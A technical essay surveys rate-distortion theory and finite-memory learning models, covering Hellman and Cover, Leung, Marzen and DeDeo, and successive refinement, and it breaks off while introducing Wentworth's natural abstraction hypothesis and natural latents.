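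Even an agent that knows all this may not reach the floor. In the example, R(0.25) is about 1.19 bits per sighting, but three labels take 1.58. The agent can narrow this gap by encoding several sightings together. Labelling three sightings separately takes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 memory states. The agent could instead record whether each sighting was an animal or a plant, and use one more bit to record whether most of the three came from the pair tiger and fern or from the pair lion and bush. If it then guesses that all three came from the majority pair, it gets the species wrong a quarter of the time, so its average error is still 0.25, but it needs only 16 states. Longer blocks come closer to 1.19 bits per sighting, but an agent that has to respond to each sighting before the next one arrives can't use them.

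The best code may also make states harder to tell apart without merging any of them. R(0.5) is about 0.94 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit needed for two labels. With the code that achieves this rate, the agent guesses the right species 61% of the time and the other species of the same kind 38% of the time, and it confuses animals with plants about 1% of the time. Each of the four states gives a different set of probabilities for the guess, so an agent with less than 2 bits must lose information but need not merge any states exactly if its code involves chance.

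The threshold of 2 bits applies when the four states are equally common. In general, some loss is unavoidable when capacity is below the entropy of what the agent observes. *Synergy Makes Direct Perception Inefficient* gives the example of four states with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, whose entropy is 1.76 bits. An encoder that can send less than this has to map some different messages to the same signal. A world can therefore contain many rare states without the agent needing much more memory on average.

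### How quickly the error falls

The rate-distortion function is always convex, so each extra bit lowers the best possible cost by no more than the previous bit did. In the example, the first bit lowers it from 5.25 to about 0.42 and the second from 0.42 to 0. For a quantity that follows a bell curve with variance σ², and a cost equal to the squared error,

R(D) = ½ log2(σ²/D)

as long as D is below σ². Each added bit then cuts the error to a quarter of what it was.

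An agent's total error can fall smoothly as its capacity grows, even when what it represents changes suddenly. *Choice at Finite Capacity* describes the best way to divide a limited number of bits among several independent, normally distributed quantities. The agent should spend its bits on the quantity with the largest remaining error, and share them equally when several are tied. If the variances are 16, 4 and 1, the first bit goes entirely to the first quantity and reduces its error to 4. The next two bits are split equally between the first and second quantities, which reduces both errors to 1. The agent should represent the third quantity only if it has more than 3 bits.

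The total error falls steadily but by less with each added bit, from 21 with no bits to 9 with one, 5 with two and 3 with three. But the agent merges all values of the third quantity until it has more than 3 bits, and only then begins to distinguish them. Whether added capacity helps gradually or in jumps may therefore depend on whether one measures total error or a particular distinction.

### When a larger world needs no more memory

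Suppose there are a thousand animal species and a thousand plant species, all equally common, with the same costs as before. An agent that tolerates an average cost of 1 still needs only one bit, because it can record whether it saw an animal or a plant and then name any species in that group. One bit would also be enough with a million species in each group. But an agent that tolerates an average cost of only 0.5 has to name the right species at least half the time, which takes about 5 bits with a thousand species in each group and about 10 bits with a million.

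Marzen and DeDeo prove that a similar division appears in worlds without such neat categories. Their model has N equally likely states, and each possible confusion has a fixed penalty drawn at random. Let d_min be the smallest of these penalties and d_mean their average. What happens as N grows depends on whether the agent tolerates an average penalty above or below d_min.

Above d_min, the number of bits levels off. In one of their examples the costs follow an exponential distribution, in which small costs are common and large ones are rare. The agent tolerates 1% of the average cost of random guessing. For any given state, about one state in a hundred is then a cheap enough substitute, so there are about ten substitutes in a world of a thousand states and ten thousand in a world of a million. The agent can choose among the substitutes at random, which takes approximately

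log2 N − log2(N/100) = log2 100 ≈ 6.6 bits.

N cancels out, so 6.6 bits are enough however large the world is. At a tolerance of 0.1%, 10 bits are enough. Both figures are upper limits, and the best codes in Marzen and DeDeo's simulations needed considerably fewer. Marzen and DeDeo found the same levelling-off with a distribution that makes very harmful confusions more common. How harmful the worst confusions are doesn't affect the limit, because this code never makes them.

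Below d_min, every mistake costs more than the agent can afford on average, so it has to identify the exact state some of the time. Marzen and DeDeo prove that, apart from corrections that become negligible for large N,

(1 − D/d_min) log2 N ≤ R(D) ≤ (1 − D/d_mean) log2 N.

The lower bound holds because each mistake adds at least d_min to the error, so an agent with average error D can be wrong at most D/d_min of the time. The upper bound comes from a simple code that is right with a fixed probability and otherwise picks a wrong state at random. If d_min is 1, d_mean is 2 and D is 0.5, the lower bound is half of log2 N and the upper bound is three quarters of it. Multiplying the number of states, N, by a thousand raises the bounds by about 5 and 7.5 bits.

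An agent with 6.6 bits has to merge more states as N grows. But in the exponential case its average loss need never exceed 1%, because the states it merges are close substitutes. A fixed memory becomes less adequate as the world grows only if the agent tries to avoid even the least harmful confusions.

This result requires the number of substitutes for each state to grow in proportion to N. Marzen and DeDeo show that it still holds if the random costs are partly correlated, but fails if the states are values of a quantity that follows a bell curve and the cost is the squared error. In that case, a wider range always takes more bits to represent at the same accuracy. Doubling the range of temperatures that an animal encounters, for example, adds one bit, because most of the new temperatures are not near-duplicates of the old ones. A new species of edible beetle may be a near-duplicate of an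 old one, but a new kind of predator may not be. How real environments grow is an empirical question that can't be settled with a model that assigns costs at random.

Marzen and DeDeo also argue that evolution should drive perception to the threshold d_min. They assume that an organism's fitness falls as D + R/β rises, where β measures how efficiently it processes information. As evolution raises β, organisms can use more bits, which lowers D toward d_min. Below d_min, the same accuracy requires more bits as N grows, so β must grow in proportion to log N to maintain it. If the world's complexity grows faster than organisms' efficiency, D should stay near d_min, where organisms can barely make the least important distinctions.

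One prediction is that, where predators' perception sets the limit, a harmless insect that imitates a toxic one should need to resemble it only about as closely as two toxic species resemble each other. But great tits learned to tell wasps from mimics more wasp-like than any living hoverfly, which suggests that imperfect hoverflies don't survive because of limits on predators' eyesight, at least with those birds. The argument also depends on the relative speed of two processes that nobody has measured together, and Marzen and DeDeo acknowledge that their model leaves out the resources needed to process information once the organism has it. It seems best to treat the threshold as a hypothesis and the two regimes as proven only for a simplified world.

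### Compressing beliefs instead of observations

In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023) limit the information that passes from an agent's beliefs to its actions, whereas the agents so far compress what they see. Their agent keeps a probability for every world it might be in and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, but only a limited number of bits from its beliefs can influence each choice. The distortion is the reward it loses by not choosing the best action.

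Such an agent groups possible worlds instead of observations. It can respond the same way to two worlds that differ in many details if the same action is good in both. The grouping should also change as the agent learns, since it doesn't need to use bits on possibilities it has already ruled out.

In one simulation, Arumugam and colleagues gave the agent three slot machines with expected payoffs of −1, 0 and 1. The agent's beliefs about each machine had a standard deviation of 1. They varied the penalty for using information. When the penalty was small, the agent chose each machine with the probability it assigned to that machine being the best, so it kept exploring. As the penalty grew, the agent gave up first on the worst machine and then on the middle one. When the penalty was very large, it chose almost at random.

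That last result probably reflects the algorithm and not the best trade-off. Always choosing the third machine requires no information about which world is the real one, so it remains a good choice however heavily the use of information is penalized. The algorithm starts from random choices and improves them over a limited number of steps, and a high penalty makes each step very small. The agent therefore does worse than its limited capacity forces it to.

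Arumugam and colleagues also prove a limit on how much such an agent loses while it learns. For T rounds with A machines whose average payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a suitable algorithm has an expected total loss, compared with always choosing the best machine, of at most

√(½ A T R) + T √D(R).

Here R is the agent's capacity in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and D(R) is the lowest average squared loss per round possible at that capacity. The first term accounts for the performance lost in acquiring the information, and the second for the performance lost by settling for a less than perfect choice.

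Take ten machines, each equally likely to be the best, so identifying the best one takes 2.3 nats. Suppose half as much information would bring the average squared loss down to 0.01. Over 50 rounds, the total loss is guaranteed to be at most 24 for the agent that seeks the best machine and 22 for the one that settles for less. Over 10,000 rounds, the limits are about 339 and 1,240. These are upper limits, so they don't prove which agent would do better, but they suggest that merging possible worlds is more attractive to an agent with little time left to benefit from what it learns.

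*On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to an agent's model of its environment. To model its surroundings exactly, a robot would have to learn the laws of motion with near-perfect accuracy. It could instead learn a simpler model that gives every action nearly the same value as the true model does. This approach differs from policy compression, which is common in research on human choice and limits how much an action can depend on the current situation.

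In this approach the agent's beliefs are exact, but storing a probability for every possible world could take far more memory than the agent saves when it acts. *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (2025) instead limits how much information the agent can retain about its past, so the agent tries to keep whatever helps to predict the future. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, is the special case in which capacity is unlimited.

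### One representation for several tasks

A code that is ideal for one task may be useless for another. Suppose the agent in the four-state example also needs to find water, and that tigers and ferns live near water while lions and bushes don't. Telling animals from plants takes one bit, and telling wet places from dry ones takes a different bit. An agent that has to perform both tasks perfectly with the same memory needs 2 bits and can't merge any of the four states.

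*Trade-Offs Between Tasks Induced by Capacity Constraints Bound the Scope of Intelligence* (Turner, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) studies when tasks conflict in this way. In its simplest example, an agent in a corridor collects two rewards. If both are to its right, it can always move right and needs no information about where it is. If there is one on each side, it has to change direction, which takes 1 bit. With less than 1 bit, it has to give up some of one reward to get more of the other.

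They then placed an agent in the centre of a three-by-three grid, with a goal in one of two outer cells. The agent could see which goal was active, but its capacity limited how much it could represent about the active goal and its own position. For each capacity, they computed the code that kept the agent's actions closest to those of the best policy. When one goal was closer or came up more often, agents with little capacity tended to specialise in it. When neither goal had an advantage, these agents hedged, for example by moving towards each of two opposite edges half the time.

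An agent with little capacity can do better on a task that needs more information for perfect behaviour. With the goals on opposite edges, 1 bit was almost enough for perfect behaviour, but performance fell sharply below that. With the goals in adjacent corners, perfect behaviour took more information, but an agent with very little capacity did better than it did with the goals on opposite edges, because some moves bring it closer to both goals. How much performance falls as capacity shrinks therefore depends on whether the agent can still group situations in a useful way.

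Turner and colleagues also prove that the agent's total reward falls short of the best possible by at most

√D(R) / (√2 (1 − γ)²),

where D(R) measures how far its action probabilities are from the best policy's, and γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. This guarantee is often weak. If γ is 0.9 and each step yields a reward of at most 1, the total can't exceed 10, and the bound is lower than that only if D(R) is below 0.02. Turner and colleagues note that the bound can become uninformative at low capacity and offer an alternative, but with these numbers the alternative requires D(R) to be even smaller. For severe limits on capacity, their simulations are more informative than their theorem.

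### Differences that take too long to extract

All these results count a bit as available if it is anywhere in memory, however long it would take to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense, the messages may contain full information about an opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited time could decipher them, but a reader who can't decipher them learns almost nothing.

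Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors that the agent is able to use. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average surprise about Y that any predictor in V achieves without seeing X, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest it achieves when it does see X. The usable information is

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

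If V includes every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose a door is unlocked when exactly one of two lamps is lit, and each lamp is lit half the time, independently of the other. Together the lamps determine whether the door is unlocked, so they contain 1 bit of information about it. But an agent that can only add up separate evidence from each lamp can do no better than guessing at random, because neither lamp is informative alone. It has no usable information even if it remembers both lamps perfectly. If an earlier step works out whether exactly one lamp is lit and passes on the answer, the agent has 1 usable bit.

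Processing can therefore increase usable information, although the data-processing inequality shows that it cannot increase mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the processing only makes existing information easier to use, so the two results are consistent. R(D) is still a lower bound on the rate for an agent with limited computation, but the lowest rate the agent can reach may be much higher.

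Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging a family of predictors never increases the lowest achievable surprise. But they point out that an agent has to choose its predictor from limited data, and that a very flexible family makes it easier to fit accidental patterns. An agent that gains capacity can therefore make worse predictions for a time.

Limited computation can also increase the amount of memory that an agent needs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* considers all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and picks the one that minimises

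length of the program + average number of bits needed to encode the data with it.

The first part, epiplexity, measures the structure in the data, and the second, time-bounded entropy, measures the randomness. A longer time limit never increases their sum.

A pseudorandom generator can expand a 128-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could store this output as a short program plus the seed. An observer with realistic limits has to store almost all of the million bits or lose some of them, and the output's epiplexity is close to zero.

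In other cases the limited observer has more structure to learn than one with unlimited time. The rules of the Game of Life are short, and an observer with unlimited time could predict any later configuration by running them. An observer that can't run them for long enough could instead learn about gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, and what happens when they collide. Its model may be much longer than the rules. An agent short of computing time can therefore have good reason to represent distinctions that a faster agent could work out when needed.

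For real data, researchers can only estimate epiplexity. One rough method is to train a neural network and add up how far its error was above its final level during training. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that such estimates don't provide an easily computed signal for training a network directly. Epiplexity also doesn't depend on the agent's goals, so a data set can have high epiplexity because of structure irrelevant to the agent's task. Working out which distinctions the agent can safely merge still requires a measure of how much each confusion would harm the agent's performance.

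## Models of learners with a fixed number of memory states

Finding an answer can take more memory than storing it. An agent needs only one bit to store which of two possible worlds it is in. But if it has to work this out from noisy evidence that arrives one piece at a time, it also needs memory to track how strong the evidence is so far. Thomas Cover and Martin Hellman began studying such learners in the late 1960s. As Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz recount in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023), researchers worked on the problem for a few decades, largely dropped it, and have recently taken it up again.

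### Two possible worlds

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, found the lowest error that a learner can reach when there are two possible worlds. Suppose a coin lands either heads two times in three or tails two times in three, and the two cases are equally likely. The learner sees an endless series of tosses. It has M memory states, each with a guess attached, and its update rule may be random. Its error is the long-run fraction of its guesses that are wrong. A learner that could keep an unlimited count of heads and tails would have an error of zero.

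A signal is I times as likely in the world it supports as in the other world, where I is the likelihood ratio. For this coin, I is 2. A learner with two memory states can do no better than follow the latest toss, which gives an error of 1/(1 + I), or 33%. More tosses don't help, because each one replaces the one before.

With a third state, the learner can be more cautious. Leung works through an example in which the states form a row, with one guess at each end and an unsure state in the middle. From the middle, the learner moves at once to the end that the next toss supports. From an end, it moves back only after a toss that supports the other world, and then only with a small probability δ. The times it spends at the right end, in the middle and at the wrong end are in the proportion

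I² : δI : 1.

At δ = 0.1 the error for the coin is about 21%. As δ shrinks, the error approaches but never reaches 1/(1 + I²), or 20%, which is the lower limit for three states. If δ is zero, the learner stays for ever at the first end it reaches, and its error jumps back to 33%. So there is no best rule, because a smaller positive δ always gives a slightly lower error. A smaller δ also makes the learner slower to correct a mistake. At δ = 0.01, a learner at the wrong end waits 150 tosses on average before leaving it.

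With M states and two equally likely worlds, the lowest error is 1/(1 + I^(M−1)), so each added state multiplies the odds of a right guess by I:

| States | Bits | Lowest error at I = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 1.58 | 20% |
| 4 | 2 | 11% |
| 8 | 3 | 0.8% |

The first bit of memory lowers the error by 17 percentage points and the second by 22. In a rate-distortion function, each added bit lowers the error by at most as much as the one before. The second bit can help more here because the learner also uses its memory to gather the evidence.

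How the learner groups histories also greatly affects its error rate. Suppose each signal is right 60% of the time, so I is 1.5, and the learner has 64 states. If it uses them to remember the last six signals exactly and goes with the majority, it is wrong about 32% of the time. If it arranges the same 64 states in a row, it can reduce its error rate to about eight in a trillion. Leung makes a similar comparison for signals that come with irrelevant detail, where the exact record does even worse because it uses states to store that detail. The row merges most of the histories that the exact record keeps separate, but it preserves which way the evidence points and how strongly.

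If one world starts out more likely than the other, a small memory may be unable to hold enough evidence to change the learner's mind. For symmetric signals like these, Hellman and Cover's condition is that evidence can do so only if the prior odds do not exceed I^(2(M−1)). With two states and I = 2, the limit is 4 to 1. If the coin is five times as likely to favour heads as tails, a two-state learner does best to always guess heads and be wrong 17% of the time. In Leung's sense, it ignores the other possibility. With three states the limit is 16 to 1, and the learner can reduce its error to about 13% by using the tosses.

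A learner that usually disregards evidence against its current view looks biased to an observer. Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, studied a learner that receives signals, with a fixed chance after each one that they stop, and then chooses once between two actions. The best use of a finite memory in this problem also produces "stickiness", a reluctance to change one's mind.

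### How much memory chance can save

The three-state rule relies on chance, and a learner that can't randomise may need far more states. Suppose a warning light flashes in one minute out of ten if a machine is faulty and in one minute out of a thousand if it is sound, and both are equally likely. A two-state learner that can't randomise does best to assume a fault only in the minute after a flash, and it is wrong 45% of the time. If it can randomise, and returns to "sound" after a quiet minute with a probability of only 1%, it is wrong about 9% of the time. A learner that can't randomise could lower its error to about 8% by waiting for 18 quiet minutes in a row before returning to "sound", but it would need 19 states.

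The amount of memory that randomization saves depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, proved that for any number of states m there are problems in which every m-state deterministic rule has an error close to 50%, while a two-state randomized rule has an error close to zero. For any single problem, however, Hellman (1972) proved in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* that a fixed number of extra bits makes up for the lack of randomization, however large the memory is, so randomization saves only a negligible share of the bits when the memory is large.

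### Three possible worlds

With three or more worlds, a learner can give up on one to learn more about the others. Leung's example has three equally likely worlds and three memory states. Each world has a signal that supports it, and in that world this signal is I times as likely as either of the other two signals.

The learner could track all three worlds by giving each a state and always moving to the world that the latest signal supports. It is then right whenever the latest signal is right, which happens with probability

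I/(I + 2).

Or it could ignore the third world, disregard signals for it, and use all three states as a row to distinguish the first two. It is then right with probability I²/(1 + I²) in each of those two worlds and never right in the third, so its overall chance is

(2/3) · I²/(1 + I²).

| I | Tracking all three | Ignoring one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 43% | 46% |
| 2 | 50% | 53% |
| 3 | 60% | 60% |
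| 6 | 75% | 65% |

Setting the two expressions equal gives I² − 4I + 3 = 0, so they are equal at I = 1, where the signals are worthless, and at I = 3. Between those values, the learner does better by ignoring one world. At I = 2, a learner that ignores one world is right 80% of the time in the other two and never in the ignored one, while a learner that tracks all three is right half the time in each.

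This compares only two mechanisms, and another rule might beat both. Finding the best rule for more than two worlds is generally intractable. But for problems with an even number of worlds, the same number of memory states, and signals of this symmetric kind, Leung considers all rules that treat the worlds they don't ignore alike. He proves that, among these, a rule that ignores half of the worlds beats every rule that ignores none if I is below about 2.7 for four worlds, 4.7 for six and 6.7 for eight. For a hundred worlds the threshold is about 99, where half of all signals support the true world. Below these thresholds, the best rules of any kind must either ignore some worlds or treat identical worlds unequally. So a learner can have good reason to ignore a possibility that is as likely and as important as the rest.

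### How much memory each possible world needs

To find out what more memory can achieve, Leung generalises the row to a star, with a central state and one branch for each of the N worlds. A signal that supports the current branch's world moves the learner outwards, and a signal that supports any other world has a small probability of moving it inwards. The further out the learner is on a branch, the more evidence it has stored for that branch's world.

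A complication is that some worlds may have no signal of their own. Suppose the possible signals are A, B and C, with these probabilities:

| World | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 40% | 50% |

No signal is more likely in world 2 than in both of the other worlds. If the learner counted each signal as support for the world where it is most likely, it would never find support for world 2. Leung instead has the learner interpret signals at random, with probabilities that depend on how likely the signal is in each world. With his weights, a learner in world 2 finds support for that world 36% of the time and for each of the others about 30% of the time. Whichever world is true gets the most support on average, although the learner may interpret the same signal differently on different occasions.

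With this design, Leung proves that the lowest possible loss L satisfies

L < K · r^⌊(M−1)/N⌋,

where K and r depend on the problem, r is below 1, and the exponent is the length of each branch, (M − 1)/N rounded down. For a given set of worlds, the loss therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of states per world increases. The star doesn't depend on how likely or how important each world is, so a learner with plenty of memory can do well without knowing either.

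Leung also proves that one more state always lowers the minimum loss, provided that learning was already worthwhile. He attaches the new state to an existing one and gives it the same guess. The learner enters and leaves the new state in response to signals, so that it lingers there mostly in worlds where that guess is relatively good. Wilson's *Supplement to "Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing"* (2014) has a similar proof for her two-action problem, under a condition that involves the chance of stopping. The improvement can be tiny, and it depends on the learner organising the larger memory well.

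The result can change if the number of worlds, N, grows with the number of memory states, M. Suppose N grows in proportion to M^h, no signal becomes overwhelmingly informative, and the worlds remain distinguishable. If h is below 1, for example because memory grows as the square of the number of worlds, the loss goes to zero. If h is 1 or more, the learner has to ignore almost all possibilities, whatever rule it uses. When the prior probability is spread evenly, its chance of being right falls to zero, even if it always has a thousand states per world. Each new world is another wrong answer that a misleading run of signals can point to, so the branches have to get longer as the number of worlds grows. The learner does better if a few worlds are much more likely than the rest. If one has a prior probability of a half, the learner can always guess that one and be right half the time.

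The threshold looks much less demanding when memory is measured in bits. Naming one of N worlds takes log2 N bits, and h is below 1 if the memory exceeds this by any fixed percentage, even 1%. But with a million worlds, an extra 1% gives only about 1.15 states per world, far too few for branches of any useful length. The limit theorem is therefore little help with that many worlds, and the number of states per world seems a better guide.

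### Which possibilities a learner should ignore

Any learner with fewer states than there are worlds has to ignore some of them, by the pigeonhole argument. Leung focuses on learners that have enough states to guess every world but still do better by ignoring some. He finds three kinds of world worth ignoring: those that are unlikely, those where a right guess gains little, and those that are hard to distinguish from another world.

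An unlikely world is worth ignoring for the same reason as the unlikely coin. A memory with M states can hold only a limited amount of evidence, so if the prior odds against a world are too great, it won't be the best guess in any state. The same is true if the reward for correctly guessing that world is low enough. When two worlds produce nearly the same signals, the learner would need many states to tell them apart, and it can make better use of those states to distinguish other worlds.

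Leung's example of the last kind is an investor who reads several favourable forecasts. The market may be strong and the analysts independent, or the market may be only moderately strong and the analysts all relying on the same source. These cases look much alike, so an investor with little memory may do best never to act on the possibility of a shared source. Psychologists call this pattern correlation neglect. In a given problem, a learner with enough memory does best to ignore none of the possible worlds.

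### Lasting disagreement

Two people with unlimited memory who see the same endless evidence will eventually agree, provided neither ruled out the truth from the start, but people with small memories may not. If there are four possible worlds and one person ignores the first two while the other ignores the last two, they will never make the same guess. Different priors can cause this, but Leung proves that a difference in memory is enough by itself.

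His proof uses three worlds and learners with one and two states. For a similar example, suppose there is a 36% chance that a coin is fair, a 32% chance that it lands heads 80% of the time, and a 32% chance that it lands tails 80% of the time. Both learners know these probabilities and see every toss.

The learner with one state can never change its guess, so it does best to always say "fair", and it is right 36% of the time. The learner with two states does best to say "biased to heads" after a head and "biased to tails" after a tail. It is right 80% of the time if the coin is biased, which comes to 51% overall. If it used one of its states for "fair", it would be right only about 45% of the time. The two-state learner is therefore right more often on average, but it never says "fair", however many tosses it sees, so it is always wrong about a fair coin, which the one-state learner always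 gets right.

A learner with only one state can't learn at all, so this is an extreme case. Leung expects learners with more states to disagree some of the time instead of always. He also proves that disagreement disappears as both memories grow, even if the learners have different priors. Other theories of disagreement assume that people interpret the evidence differently or are biased towards confirming their views. In *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, confirmation bias and belief polarization result from using a small memory well.

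### Testing the assumptions

All of these results assume that the true world never changes. Monte and Said (2010), in *Learning in Hidden Markov Models with Bounded Memory*, let it switch between two possibilities with probability α in each period. If each signal is right with probability q and

α ≥ q(1 − q),

a learner with two states does as well as a Bayesian with unlimited memory. With q = 0.8 and α = 0.2, for example, both guess the next period's world correctly 68% of the time. If the world never changed, the two-state learner would be right 80% of the time and the unlimited one always. The gap closes because old evidence goes out of date, which hurts the unlimited learner more.

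More memory helps if changes are rarer, but the best way to use it may be different. Monte and Said prove that the best symmetric two-state rule never randomizes, however rarely the world changes. They conclude that a learner in a changing world need not have the biases Wilson found. A learner that waits 150 tosses before it doubts its view would also be slow to notice a change.

Leung's learner never finds out whether its guesses are right. If it did, it could try each guess in turn and keep the first that succeeded, so N memory states would be enough for it to end up always right. Noisy feedback helps much less. Monte and Said's learner sees its payoffs, but a payoff is only another noisy signal about the world. In *The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory* (Cover and Hellman, 1970), the learner also chooses which of two experiments to run next, so its choices affect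 what it observes. Leung's results therefore seem most relevant to questions that experience never clearly settles, such as whether one's sources are independent.

The models also give the learner unlimited time but no clock. Berg and colleagues point out that if a clock didn't count toward memory, a learner distinguishing two possible worlds could make its error arbitrarily small with only three states. They exclude rules that use such a clock because a real one takes up memory, about log2 n bits to count n signals. A learner with limited time also has to balance memory against the number of signals. In 2023, Berg and colleagues knew of no non-trivial problem for which anyone had fully worked out this trade-off.

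These models assume that the learner starts with the best possible rule, or one very close to it, and this seems to be their hardest assumption to defend. Designing such a rule requires knowing all the possible worlds and how likely each signal is in each. M doesn't include the memory needed to store the rule or the computation needed to find it, although people in experiments will pay to avoid complex rules.

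Some of the results hold without perfect design. Leung proves that the star still reaches zero loss with enough memory if the learner sometimes moves to a neighbouring state by accident. For learners that don't know the signal probabilities exactly, *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a rule with S + 1 states that does at least as well in the worst case as any rule with S. Wilson shows that one can also treat the best rule as an equilibrium among separate players, each controlling one memory state, so no player would gain by departing from it alone.

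These results make it more plausible that a real learner with ample memory could do well, but they give less support to the claim that real learners ignore the right things. A learner with a badly designed rule may ignore a possibility that it had enough memory to track, and its guesses alone would not show whether the cause was the rule or a lack of memory.

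## Whether a smaller agent's categories are coarser versions of a larger agent's

A smaller agent's categories aren't always coarser versions of a larger agent's. The larger agent has more internal states, so it can keep more distinctions, but it may drop some that the smaller agent keeps. If it keeps them all, the smaller agent's partition is a coarsening of the larger agent's, and the two partitions nest. Nesting can fail even when both agents see the same world, have the same goal and use their memory perfectly.

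Suppose a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent stores one of M labels and later guesses the number from the label. To minimize its mean squared error, it divides the interval into M equal groups and guesses the midpoint of the labeled group, which gives an error of 1/(12M²). With two labels, the boundary is at 1/2 and the error is 1/48. With three, the boundaries are at 1/3 and 2/3 and the error is 1/108. The agent with two labels therefore separates 0.4 from 0.6, while the agent with three labels merges them in its middle group.

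The larger agent's guesses are still closer to both numbers. It guesses 0.5 each time, for a squared error of 0.01, whereas the smaller agent guesses 0.25 and 0.75, for a squared error of 0.0225. But when asked whether a number is above 1/2, the smaller agent would always be right and the larger one only five times in six.

The larger agent could keep the boundary at 1/2 and use its third label to divide one of the halves. Its average squared error would then be 5/384, 41% more than with the best three groups. An agent that gains a third label must either accept this extra error or move the boundary and lose the old distinction.

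For this source, the best N groups subdivide the best M groups only if N is a multiple of M. Four groups subdivide two, and eight subdivide four, so an agent that gains whole bits never loses a boundary. This depends on the distribution being uniform. Equitz and Cover (1991) point out in *Successive Refinement of Information* that it fails for a number that follows a bell curve. The best two groups meet at the mean, and the best four keep that boundary and add one about 0.98 standard deviations away on either side. But the best eight have boundaries at about 0.50 and 1.05 standard deviations from the mean, and none at 0.98. An agent with eight labels therefore merges values 0.9 and 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, which an agent with four labels separates.

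### When a coarse description can grow into a fine one

Equitz and Cover studied a sender who first describes some data with a few bits and later adds more, as when an image appears blurred and then sharpens. The sender may encode long blocks of numbers together. The first stage uses R₁ bits per number and leaves an average error of D₁, and the second brings the total to R₂ bits and the error down to D₂. The source is successively refinable if both stages can reach the limit that the rate-distortion function sets, so that splitting the description into two stages adds no error.

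Let X be the true value, Y₁ the coarse guess and Y₂ the fine guess. Equitz and Cover prove that refinement without loss is possible if and only if there are optimal codes for the two error levels that satisfy

p(y₁, y₂ | x) = p(y₂ | x) · p(y₁ | y₂).

This means that one can produce the coarse guess from the fine guess alone, without looking at the true value again. The coarse guess then contains no information about the world that the fine guess lacks, which is what coarsening amounts to when codes involve chance. (*On Finite Blocklength Lossy Source Coding* (2023) credits Koshelev with an earlier condition that is sufficient for refinement.)

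The bell curve with squared error satisfies the condition. A sender who encodes long blocks of numbers can choose the first bit per number without knowing whether a second will follow, and each bit still cuts the error to a quarter of its previous value. So the clash between four groups and eight comes from labelling each number separately. Any source with finitely many states also satisfies the condition if all mistakes count equally. According to *Universality of Logarithmic Loss in Lossy Compression* (2017), any such source also satisfies it when the guess is a set of probabilities and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true state.

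Equitz and Cover also give a source for which the smaller agent's categories are not coarser versions of the larger agent's. The source has three values, 1, 2 and 3, and the error is the distance between the value and the guess. The value is 2 one time in ten, and otherwise 1 or 3 equally often. An agent with about 0.03 bits per value does best to guess 2 about 30% of the time, as a compromise between 1 and 3. The value is 2 in 11.7% of those cases and in 9.3% of the others, so the guess is slightly informative about whether the value is 2. An agent with about 0.31 bits, ten times the capacity, does best to guess only 1 or 3. The value is then 2 in exactly 10% of cases after either guess, so the larger agent's guess contains no information about whether the value is 2.

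The effect is tiny here, and I know of no reason to think it is typical.

 

Other failures are known: *Strong Successive Refinability and Rate-Distortion-Complexity Tradeoff* (2015) lists symmetric mixtures of bell curves under squared error.

Even when a source satisfies the condition, the categories of two separately built agents may not nest. Take four equally common states, A, B, C and D, where all mistakes are equally bad. An agent can be right half the time with two labels and three quarters of the time with three, whichever states it groups. The smaller agent might therefore use the optimal grouping {A, B} and {C, D}, and the larger agent the optimal grouping {A, C}, {B} and {D}. The smaller agent then separates A from C, while the larger one doesn't. Equitz and Cover's theorem shows that nested codes exist for such a source, but not that agents will find them.

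### The case that the world fixes the categories

The costs and probabilities in these examples allow many different boundaries. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that the real world allows far fewer. *Natural Abstraction* (2022), an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, states his natural abstraction hypothesis in two parts. The first is that, for most systems, the information that is relevant far away has many fewer dimensions than the system itself, and that these summaries are the high-level concepts people typically use. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same concepts.

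Wentworth's standard example, which he repeats in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), is a gas in a box. Each collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so an observer who starts with even a little soon can't predict anything about the gas beyond what follows from its energy, its volume and the number of molecules. Wentworth argues that this is a fact about the gas, so it holds equally for a human, an alien or a superintelligence. He generalises this in what he calls the Telephone Theorem, according to which information that travels over a long time or distance must be approximately conserved.

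If most of the world is like this, a small agent could keep nearly everything useful for long-range prediction, and a larger agent would keep the same things. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents.

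A card game can illustrate their definitions. A dealer secretly picks a suit and draws two cards from it, returning the first before drawing the second. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two cards. A latent Λ mediates between them if they are independent once one knows Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

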